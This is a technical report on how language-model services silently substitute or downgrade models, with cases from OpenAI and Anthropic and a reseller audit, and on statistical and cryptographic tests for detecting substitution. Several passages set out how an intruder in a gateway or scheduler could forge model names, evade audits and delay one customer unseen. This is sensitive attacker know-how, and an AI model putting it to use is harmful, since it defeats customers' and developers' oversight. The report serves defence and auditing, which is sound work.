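Developers redirect requests for many ordinary reasons. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a set of models behind a router that switched to deeper reasoning when needed (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025, OpenAI began testing another switch, for sensitive and emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that this switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, users got no other notice.

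The following month, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described using the router to send parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to better-suited models. This was probably good for many of those users, but it also makes changing models mid-conversation normal for the service, so a malicious change is harder to recognise.

The clearest example of a downgrade involves GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI could not rule out that the model was able to automate serious cyberattacks, so it treated the model as if it was. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among the safeguards. A fast classifier identifies conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model rates their risk.

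OpenAI set these monitors to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. On a test set of deliberately difficult examples, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model responses that the second monitor flagged were actually high-risk or harmful. These percentages could be much higher in everyday use, but plenty of harmless requests were bound to go to the weaker model.

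A week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a paying user noticed that Codex was much slower and felt different, so they turned on detailed logging. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) shows that on the evening of 12 February, the model field of a logged response contained a version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025. The user later wrote that the rerouting came back even after they verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

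OpenAI had announced the practice in general terms and the response identified the model correctly, but the product didn't tell the user. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a participant quotes the company's plan to add notices to every version of Codex. By the end of April, Vaughan could list both a notice in the product and the model field as ways to spot rerouting. He also writes that repeated flags led OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests.

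A switch that can downgrade a single account would suit an attacker with a particular victim. The attacker might not need to control the router. If the router acts on the safety monitor's verdicts, an attacker who had compromised the monitor could return false verdicts until all the victim's requests went to the weaker model. The victim would see a genuine notice and would probably blame an oversensitive classifier. No published case of this appears to exist, but the way the components interact would allow it.

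The model field reveals rerouting when the reported name is accurate, but it is nearly useless if the gateway is compromised. The field is ordinary text in the response, so a gateway that can replace a tool call can also replace the model name. The product notice is no safer if it depends on information that passes through the same gateway.

For its API, OpenAI instead said it might temporarily revoke access to GPT-5.3-Codex when activity passed certain thresholds. Requests would then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". The API documentation still described this arrangement for later models. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT* adds that a check may also delay an answer or cause it to be withheld, in the API as well as in ChatGPT and Codex.

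An error is better for security than a silent substitution because the customer's software can detect that it didn't get the model it requested. But a gateway between the customer and the model could catch the error, send the request to another model and return that model's answer without reporting the switch. Gateways already redirect traffic around errors for legitimate reasons. GitHub (2026) reported on 20 July 2026 that it was automatically rerouting traffic from Copilot, its coding assistant, to limit disruption while an upstream provider was returning errors for GPT-5.3-Codex.

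### Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025

A routing fault can lower quality for weeks even when every server runs the right model. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to a bug, and there is no sign of an attack.

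At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. In the hypothetical service, 0.8% would be about 3,300 requests an hour and 16% about 67,000.

The effect depended heavily on which service customers used to reach the model. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 0.18%, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

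The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. Operators often make routing sticky on purpose, to make use of the prefix cache.

Sticky routing concentrates the same number of bad calls in fewer tasks. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 calls to finish a task, and 0.8% of calls go to a bad server. If each call were routed independently, about 55% of tasks would include at least one bad call, but few would include more than two or three. If routing were perfectly sticky, so that every call in a task went to the same server, 0.8% of tasks would get a bad server for all 100 calls and the rest would be unaffected. Real routing falls in between, which helps explain why some users complained bitterly while others noticed nothing.

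The fault was also hard to find. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the fault partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Removing these controls would be a poor solution because they also protect customers from curious employees.

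Two other bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One corrupted some answers with odd characters or broken code, and the other interfered with how the model chose its next token. Both arose on the inference workers, so an intruder in a token-only tier could not have caused them by changing routes. They made the evidence harder to interpret, because Anthropic received complaints about several symptoms that varied by model and platform.

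Anthropic had trouble telling the first reports in early August from the usual complaints, and began investigating late in the month when they became more frequent and persistent. According to the incident report on Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the Sonnet 4 routing problem ended on 4 September, a month after it began. Anthropic had identified all three causes by 12 September and finished rolling out its fixes over the following days. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* notes that internal checks had missed the problems and that the company found them through users' reports.

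An intruder who misrouted only one customer's requests could be much harder to catch. The hypothetical customer who sends 2,000 requests a day accounts for 0.02% of the service's traffic, a fortieth of the share that Anthropic's bug affected in its early weeks. Misrouting all of that customer's requests would barely change any service-wide average.

An accurate model field would not have revealed this problem either, because the misconfigured servers were still running Sonnet 4, as the customer expected. If the developer has a badly configured pool of servers, an attacker who wants worse answers can send requests there instead of to a different model.

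### What three resellers delivered

The strongest evidence of model substitution for profit comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to closed models in places where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the results were written up.

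The researchers tested three of the more popular services between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from each, 24 endpoints in total, and sent the same questions to these endpoints and to the official APIs. They also used a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. The table shows the closest match for each endpoint.

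| Model sold | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As sold |
| GPT-5-mini | As sold, but a loose match | As sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As sold, but a loose match | As sold | As sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As sold | As sold | As sold |
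| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | As sold, but a loose match | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. The tool's error rate was a few per cent in tests on servers running known models, which is far too low to explain this many mismatches.

The individual matches are less certain. In four of the eleven, the matched model is stronger or newer than the one the customer ordered, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and a provider cheating its customers would have little reason to make that swap. Two GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model that small is very unlikely to have come so close. Something other than the standard GPT-5 service probably answered,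 but the fingerprint match to GLM-4-9B may well be wrong.

The match between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, because service H's endpoint also became much less accurate on the mathematics test. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.93% on difficult science questions, compared with 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. On the mathematics test, it scored 3.33%, compared with 14.44%. A buyer who tried only the science questions would have seen almost no difference. Service H charged 9% more than the official price for this endpoint.

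Across the 24 endpoints, price relative to the official price did not predict how much accuracy fell, though a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

The audit also reports a performance difference of up to 47.21 percentage points, but this is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks, because the fingerprints at all three services matched the model in question, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference comes from questions in the US medical licensing exam, where the official API answered 83.82% correctly and the three services each answered about 37% correctly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services may have been running the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or reduced to save money. In that case customers got the right weights but much worse performance, as with the lowered effort setting in Claude Code.

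The results are strong evidence that some sellers did not deliver what they advertised, but they don't establish who was responsible. A reseller may buy from another reseller, as in the chains that Liu and colleagues found, and may itself have been deceived. The researchers use the term "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the offer and the evidence, without attributing intent to the operator. Their figures describe three services chosen partly for popularity, so 45.83% is not an estimate for the whole market.

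The audit provides even less evidence about intruders, who have a different motive. A dishonest seller charges for an expensive model, runs a cheap one and keeps the difference. An intruder in a gateway doesn't receive the customers' payments, so any saving goes to the gateway's operator.

The intruder could still profit by answering some of the victim's requests with a cheap model and using the expensive calls this frees up, though this is an inference and no published case seems to involve it. Stolen use of a model normally shows up as extra spending, but this swap would leave the customer's bill unchanged. At 1.6 cents a request, the hypothetical customer would still pay $32 a day for 2,000 requests, and taking half of them would be worth $16 a day to the intruder. If the cheap model cost a tenth as much, the intruder would pay $1.60 a day for the replacements. This is little money from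 one customer, but a busy gateway may serve thousands.

This evidence doesn't show how often substitution happens inside a developer's own stack. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used the official APIs as their baseline, so if an intruder had switched the model there, their method would have treated its output as correct.

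## How a substituted model can be detected

To detect a substitution, somebody has to compare the answers with a reference that the intruder doesn't control. The developer holds the weights and can compute what the model should have produced, but a customer of a closed model can compare answers only with other answers.

### Weak signals

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked four open models identity questions, 500 times each. The models gave their family and developer, but their answers about size or numerical precision were right less than 5% of the time. A smaller or older model from the same family would therefore usually pass, and a system prompt that assigned a false identity defeated most of the test. A wrong name is also weak evidence of substitution. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*,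 found that a genuine DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

A compromised gateway can replace the model field in the response, so the field is more useful against an intruder who controls only the routing rules. If the inference worker fills in the field and nobody changes it on the way back, the customer can read which version answered.

Benchmarks catch large drops in quality but miss small ones. Cai and colleagues compared models with quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory and computing time. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. A customer would need about 250,000 independent questions for each model to detect that difference as reliably as in the earlier example of an altered prompt. Benchmark questions are also public, so whoever controls the routing can recognise them.

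Speed is no better as evidence. A smaller model usually answers faster, but so does the right model when the server is idle or the prefix cache is warm. A change in speed is still a good reason to check the logs, as it was for the user whom OpenAI rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What a test has to decide

Models choose tokens partly at random, so two answers from the same model to the same prompt usually differ. They can differ even with the randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services, set to always pick the most likely token, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model. Small differences in how machines round numbers can change one token, which then changes the text that follows.

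Honest providers also choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. A provider may also exclude very unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. The auditor therefore has to test whether the text could have come from the claimed model under *any* legitimate configuration. Statisticians call the hypothesis that it did a composite null hypothesis, because it covers many possible distributions of answers.

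A test that checks only whether two services differ would flag far too many honest ones. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers of the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute the differences to numerical precision and low-level software.

A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest service, and its power is the probability that it flags a real substitution. Accepting more configurations as legitimate lowers the test's false-alarm rate but usually reduces its power.

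### From matching tokens to ranking answers

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced model equality testing. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages:

MMD² = (matches within the trusted set) + (matches within the API's set) − 2 × (matches between the sets)

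If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. If pairs within each set share 12 tokens on average but pairs across the sets share only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The auditor judges whether 6 is large by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and counting how often chance alone gives a value of at least 6.

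The test worked poorly against partial substitution. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit copy into those of the original model. With 20% of the answers substituted, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest service.

Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, gave a stronger signal. But to use them, a customer needs a copy of the model's weights for comparison and an API that returns log-probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the top 20 tokens at each position, and Anthropic's returned none.

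Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needed only one API answer per prompt. A trusted local copy writes 100 answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets a score based on how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its own tokens stood. The API's answer then gets a rank *r* among the *m* local ones:

r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / m

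*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local answers and ties with none, *r* is 0.73. Over *n* prompts, an honest API should produce ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts them, writes *r*(i) for the *i*-th smallest, and measures the departure from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

The test's power, averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100%, was 0.39 for a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B and 0.05 for an 8-bit copy, which is no better than chance.

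### API-TAIL step by step

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *API-TAIL* to answer the composite question. They reasoned that a legitimate setting slightly shifts all the answers in a batch, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that are odd under any setting.

The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each. The auditor then runs every answer through a trusted copy of the claimed model, which gives the probability of every possible token at each position. A token's surprisal is −ln(p), where *p* is its probability, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. The entropy at a position is the average surprisal to expect there if the model itself were choosing. Each answer gets a score that depends on the temperature *T*:

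S(T) = sum over the answer's tokens of (surprisal − entropy)

V(T) = sum over the same positions of the variance of the surprisal

z(T) = S(T) / √V(T)

The score *z* measures how many standard deviations more surprising the answer is than a typical answer from the claimed model. If the auditor uses the right model and temperature, *z* should be close to 0 and rarely above 3.

Suppose that, at a temperature of 0.5, the model always has two plausible tokens, a common one with a 90% probability and a rare one with 10%. Their surprisals are 0.105 and 2.303. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, and the variance is 0.435. An answer of 20 tokens should contain about two rare ones. If it contains seven:

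S = 7 × (2.303 − 0.325) + 13 × (0.105 − 0.325) = 11.0

V = 20 × 0.435 = 8.7

z = 11.0 / √8.7 = 3.7

This suspicious answer may only mean that the provider used a higher temperature. At 1.0, the same two tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25%, so honest answers contain five rare tokens on average, and about 21% contain seven or more. An auditor who assumed a temperature of 0.5 would therefore flag about 43 of 200 honest answers as suspicious.

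API-TAIL avoids this by fitting one temperature to the whole batch. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. In the example, the fitted temperature would be near 1.0. The answer with seven rare tokens then scores only 1.0, and fewer than one honest answer in the batch should score above 3. An answer with twelve rare tokens still scores 3.6.

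The auditor counts the number of answers, *K*, that score above 3 at the fitted temperature. To set a threshold, the auditor generates answers with the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt. For each configuration, the auditor simulates audits to find a count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time. The highest of these counts is the threshold, and the test flags the service if *K* exceeds it. For batches of 200, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

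Mei and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, on 26 ordinary endpoints that they judged honest. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. If they had not included repetition and similar penalties in the configurations they counted as legitimate, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers.

Some less ordinary endpoints still failed the test. One openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A flag therefore means that the service has a configuration the auditor didn't anticipate, which may or may not involve another model. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

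To measure power, the researchers mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed model. They tested 16 settings, each combining a claimed model, a substitute and an answer length. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the settings. In the main experiments with short answers, adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank-based test had zero power once the researchers calibrated them to accept the same configurations.

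The table gives the power for Qwen3.8-27B at 10% substitution.

| Substitute | Short answers, 200 requests | Short answers, 400 requests | Long answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper sibling | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
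| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

### Why a rollback is hard to see

All three settings with power below 0.69 involve the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. In the worst one, even replacing 25% of the answers raised the power only to 0.07. Qwen3.6-27B presumably shares much of its training with its successor, so little in its answers is improbable under the newer model.

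This is a serious weakness against an attacker inside a developer's stack, because some workers may well still have the previous release loaded. API-TAIL measures how typical the text is, and a model can produce text very similar to its successor's while being vulnerable to a trick that the successor resists.

The test might work better if the attacker replaced every answer, but Mei and colleagues replaced at most 25%. API-TAIL fits the temperature to the whole batch, so a closely related model that wrote every answer might also shift the fitted temperature and become harder to detect.

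Customers can instead check whether the model has changed since an earlier date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly requested a single token and compared its average log-probabilities with earlier ones. This method could detect a change as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how a customer with no special access can detect changes between two dates.

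Neither method can show whether a change is malicious, and both require a baseline recorded before the attack. An alarm is most informative when the customer requested a dated version, because the developer has promised not to change it. The customer could test for a rollback more directly with tasks that the old version failed and the new one passes.

### Testing a closed model from outside

Customers can't run API-TAIL on a closed model because they don't have its weights. But if they suspect a third-party gateway of substituting another model, they can use the developer's official API as the reference.

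In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask about facts so obscure that the genuine model either barely knows them or gives the same wrong answer each time. They first measure how often the official API's answers differ from its earlier ones, then test whether the gateway's answers differ from those more often. If the official rate is at most 10%, 100 questions should produce no more than about ten mismatches from the genuine model, and the probability of twenty or more is at most about 0.2%.

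One test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials. In simulations, it detected 95% of gateways that substituted the model in 15% of requests. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. On real gateways, the test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints.

Cheaper tests use biases in how models choose at random. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeat five simple multiple-choice questions over 250 requests, which costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents. Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask for random numbers and strings. Their test detected 30% substitution 85% of the time with 80 requests, among the pairs of models it could separate.

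Auditors can also run a classifier that recognises a model by its writing style, but it misses some substitutions that begin partway through a conversation. Tian found that such a classifier recognised Claude Haiku substituted for Claude Sonnet 87% of the time when Haiku had written the whole conversation. When Sonnet had written the first four turns, the rate fell to 54% because Haiku's writing became more like Sonnet's. Random-number questions still exposed every substitute after these switches. But long conversations also change how a genuine model answers those questions, so comparing its answers with references from fresh conversations caused false alarms.

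Tian's method sends the same conversation to the official API four times and ranks the gateway's reply among the four official ones. The rank becomes a number *u* between 0 and 1, with low values for replies that look least like the claimed model. One turn is weak evidence, because even a genuine reply has a one-in-five chance of coming last. The auditor therefore adds up −2 ln(u) over several turns and flags the conversation if the total is too high. After four turns, the method detected 81% of substitutions and flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. It needed 16 official replies, which cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

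Miao and colleagues point out that tests based only on returned text can't distinguish a different model from a hidden prompt or another change in the service. A gateway may also treat test questions differently from ordinary traffic. Tian's method is less vulnerable to this because the gateway receives only a normal conversation.

### Replaying an answer with the same random seed

A developer can remove most of the randomness that makes these tests difficult. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". The inference worker and a separate, trusted verifier use the same weights and the same seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random choices.

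For each possible next token, the model computes a raw score called a logit. Many serving systems add random noise, multiplied by the temperature, and pick the token with the highest total. A verifier with the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. Suppose two tokens have logits of 5.0 and 4.6, and the seed gives noise of −0.1 and 0.8 at a temperature of 1. The totals are 4.9 and 5.4, so the worker should return the second token, although the first was more likely. The verifier records a gap of 0.5 if the answer contains the first token, and zero if it contains the second.

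The verifier can check a finished answer in a single pass, which is faster than generating it again. Rounding differences between honest machines still change a few tokens, but more than 98% of tokens matched in the tests. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with that from honest runs.

With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit copies from the original model with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detecting a model with only its working memory compressed to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test substitution by an older release. But separately trained releases usually differ from each other more than a model differs from its 4-bit copy, so the method should detect a rollback that API-TAIL would miss.

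Who can run each test depends mainly on who has the weights.

| Who is checking | Available reference | Best available test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model, through a third-party gateway | The official API | Obscure facts, or ranking replies to the same conversation | Can't separate substitution from other changes |
| Customer of a closed model, connected directly to the developer | Past answers, or another customer's account | Change detection | Legitimate updates also cause alarms |
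| Customer of an open model | Their own copy of the weights | API-TAIL, or replay if the provider shares the seed and sampling method | Close relatives can escape API-TAIL |
| Developer | The weights, seeds and worker records | Token-DiFR | Needs trustworthy records of what the customer ordered and received |

Customers of open models can also replay answers generated at temperature zero, since there is no sampling noise to reproduce. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could serve those requests properly and cheat on the rest.

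### One customer in 100,000

Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of answers, since a systematic fault affects answers consistently. A random sample could miss an attack on a single customer, which isn't systematic.

Suppose the hypothetical service has 100,000 customers who each send 100 requests a day, and an intruder reroutes every request from one customer. An outside auditor who tests from another account will never see a substituted answer, however many requests they send. Fang and colleagues list the user's account among the things that routing may depend on.

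A developer who samples from all traffic can at least encounter the victim's requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin give the probability of seeing at least one telltale answer in *m* requests as at least 1 − (1 − εq)^m. Here ε is the share of requests that the attacker substitutes and *q* is the probability that a substituted answer gives itself away. To keep the chance of a miss below δ, the auditor needs:

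m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

If the test is perfect (*q* = 1), 30 requests are enough for a 95% chance of detecting a substitution that affects 10% of requests. If the attacker substitutes the model for only one customer in 100,000, the same chance of detection takes about 300,000 requests. An audit of 200 requests would have a 0.2% chance of including even one from that customer.

Real tests do much worse, because a sample of 300,000 would contain only about three of the victim's answers. If the scores of honest answers followed a normal distribution, about 400 in that sample would be above 3 on API-TAIL's scale. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, a test that judged each answer separately could flag only one honest answer in 6 million.

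When the substitute closely resembles the original, the number of requests needed to detect it grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If 200 requests were enough to detect 10% substitution, detecting this attack would take 20 billion, which is more than five years of the service's entire traffic.

Testing each account separately raises the victim's share of its batch to 100%, but it also produces many false alarms. With 100,000 accounts and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms to find one real case.

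The victim is in a much better position than a random auditor to detect a substitution, because every request it sends produces evidence. It could ask another customer of the same model to run the same tests, then compare its own answers with that customer's. This would probably expose a switch to a very different model, but not necessarily a rollback to an earlier version.

### Signals from the inference workers

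Each worker can identify the weights it has loaded, so the developer doesn't have to infer the version from the text. The worker can send the request's ID, the account and a hash of the weights directly to a separate log that the gateway and router can't alter. The developer then compares the logged version with the one each customer ordered.

This check can cover every request. At 200 bytes per record, the hypothetical service would produce 2 gigabytes of records a day, the same amount as its rate limiter. The check would find 100 mismatches for the targeted customer on the first day, however similar the two versions' answers were.

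Comparing the requested model with the one in the worker's log reveals a substitution only if the record of the request is also reliable. If the intruder controls only the router, the gateway's record is good enough. An intruder in the gateway could change the model's name before the request is recorded, and the worker's log would then match the altered request. To detect that, the customer has to receive a copy of the worker's record that the gateway can't forge.

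A version record also misses servers that run the right weights with the wrong configuration, as in Anthropic's misrouting incident. The worker could include its configuration in the record, but a bug might make that entry wrong too. Karvonen and colleagues offer a second method, Activation-DiFR, that checks the computation. The worker compresses some of the model's internal values into a short fingerprint, and a verifier with the weights recomputes it. The method detected 4-bit copies from two tokens of output and doesn't require a shared seed.

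In favourable conditions, the fingerprints needed less than 0.4 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit working memory very reliably. For the hypothetical service's 8 billion output tokens a day, that is about 3 gigabytes. With different hardware on the two sides, the fingerprints for one model needed 30 bytes per token for the same reliability, or 240 gigabytes a day.

The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A worker could produce a valid fingerprint by running the right model on text from elsewhere, whereas Token-DiFR also checks how the worker chose each token. Both methods need the full prompt and answer, so a developer that promises zero retention would have to run them before discarding the text. Version records don't require the text, so the developer can keep them for every customer and use replay to check a sample or respond to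 a complaint.

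## What control of the batch scheduler adds

An attacker who controls the batch scheduler can mainly delay one customer's requests, waste computing time and learn which customers send the same text. These attacks can leave the prompt, the model version and the answer unchanged, so checking version records or replaying requests would not reveal them.

### What the scheduler decides

A worker has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, but one read can serve many requests, so workers run requests in batches. In the older, static method, a batch ran until its longest answer ended. With continuous batching, the scheduler checks the batch after every step, which typically adds one token to each running answer. When an answer ends, a waiting request can take its place immediately.

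Memory limits batch size because the worker keeps intermediate results for every token in every running request. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these results take up roughly a megabyte per token, so a request of 4,800 tokens would need nearly 5 gigabytes. Many newer models need less. When memory runs out, the scheduler either delays new requests or pauses running ones, whose results the worker must later reload or recompute.

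These results can stay in memory after a request ends, which is what makes a prefix cache possible. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how the scheduler finds them. Like llm-d's endpoint picker, the scheduler compares block hashes, and it hashes each full block together with the hash of the block before it. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) writes this as:

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

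Two requests can share a block only if their prompts are identical up to the end of that block. In one of vLLM's examples, blocks hold four tokens and a new prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one. The scheduler reuses two blocks, or eight tokens, because the third block matches only in part. When it needs space, it discards the blocks that have gone unused the longest.

| Decision | Information it needs | What an intruder could do |
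|---|---|---|
| Which waiting request goes next | Arrival time and priority; in some systems, the length of the cached match | Keep one customer at the back |
| Which requests run together | Lengths and free memory | Surround a customer with heavy requests, or run half-empty batches |
| Which server's cache to use (usually the router's decision) | Load and hashes | Send a request where nothing is cached |
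| Which cached blocks to keep | Hashes and time of last use | Discard one customer's blocks |
| Which request to pause or refuse when memory runs out | Lengths and order of arrival | Pick the same customer every time |

None of these decisions requires readable text. vLLM's scheduler still holds every prompt as token IDs, because it computes the hashes itself. A developer could compute the hashes elsewhere and give the scheduler only the results. With plain hashes, though, an attacker who knows all but one token of a block could still find the missing token by hashing every candidate, a few hundred thousand at most, and checking which one matches. A keyed hash would prevent this if the scheduler didn't hold the key.

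### Delaying one customer

A small change in priority can hurt one customer badly without affecting the average. Suppose a server admits one request at a time, each takes a tenth of a second on average, and the server is busy 90% of the time (ρ = 0.9). With random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, a new request finds R = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 seconds of work left on the current one, on average. If ρₒ is the part of the load that comes from everyone else, the average waits are:

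One queue for everybody: R / (1 − ρ)

One customer always goes last, wait for everyone else: R / (1 − ρₒ)

One customer always goes last, wait for that customer: R / ((1 − ρₒ)(1 − ρ))

In a single queue, everybody waits 0.9 seconds. The hypothetical customer with 2,000 requests a day accounts for 0.02% of the load, so ρₒ is 0.8998. If the scheduler always puts this customer last, their wait rises to 9 seconds, and an agent they run would take over 13 minutes longer to finish a task that needs 100 calls. Everyone else's wait falls by less than two thousandths of a second. The average over all requests remains exactly 0.9 seconds, so monitoring it would not reveal the delay. An alarm on the slowest 1% of requests would probably miss it too, because the customer sends far fewer than 1% of all requests.

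On a server at 50% load, the same change would raise the customer's wait only from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The attack therefore works best at busy times, when a customer is also most likely to accept the delay as normal.

How many requests an intruder can delay depends on how many schedulers they control. The hypothetical service would need about 13 servers like this one, so an intruder in a single scheduler would delay roughly 155 of the customer's 2,000 requests if they were spread evenly. Cache-aware routing could raise that number by sending the customer's conversations back to the same server. No intruder is publicly known to have used a scheduler this way, so these estimates rest on queueing theory.

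Outsiders can also slow a shared server, but only by sending enough traffic. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) first tried requests that provoke very long answers. Even when these made up 50% to 75% of the load, ordinary users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, because continuous batching lets short requests start and finish while long ones are still running. Exhausting the server's cache memory worked far better, with the longest waits ranging from 75 to 742 times normal across different tests. The researchers used their own vLLM servers, and a large commercial service would be harder to fill. Fair queuing, which shares capacity among customers, should help against outsiders, but it doesn't help against an intruder in the scheduler, because the scheduler enforces it.

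The intruder can also slow an answer that is already running by choosing which requests run alongside it. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured a request with 10,000 tokens of context while others with 128,000 tokens ran beside it. One of these longer requests raised the time per output token by 38.3%, and two raised it by 79.7%, to 14.39 milliseconds. At that speed, an 800-token answer takes 11.5 seconds instead of 6.4.

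### Making the same work cost more

Poor batching costs the operator money. When reading memory is the bottleneck, a step for eight requests can take almost as long as a step for thirty-two. If the scheduler kept to batches of eight in that case, the operator would need nearly four times as many workers for the same traffic. The operator would notice a change of that size across the whole service, but might not notice a slight one on a few servers.

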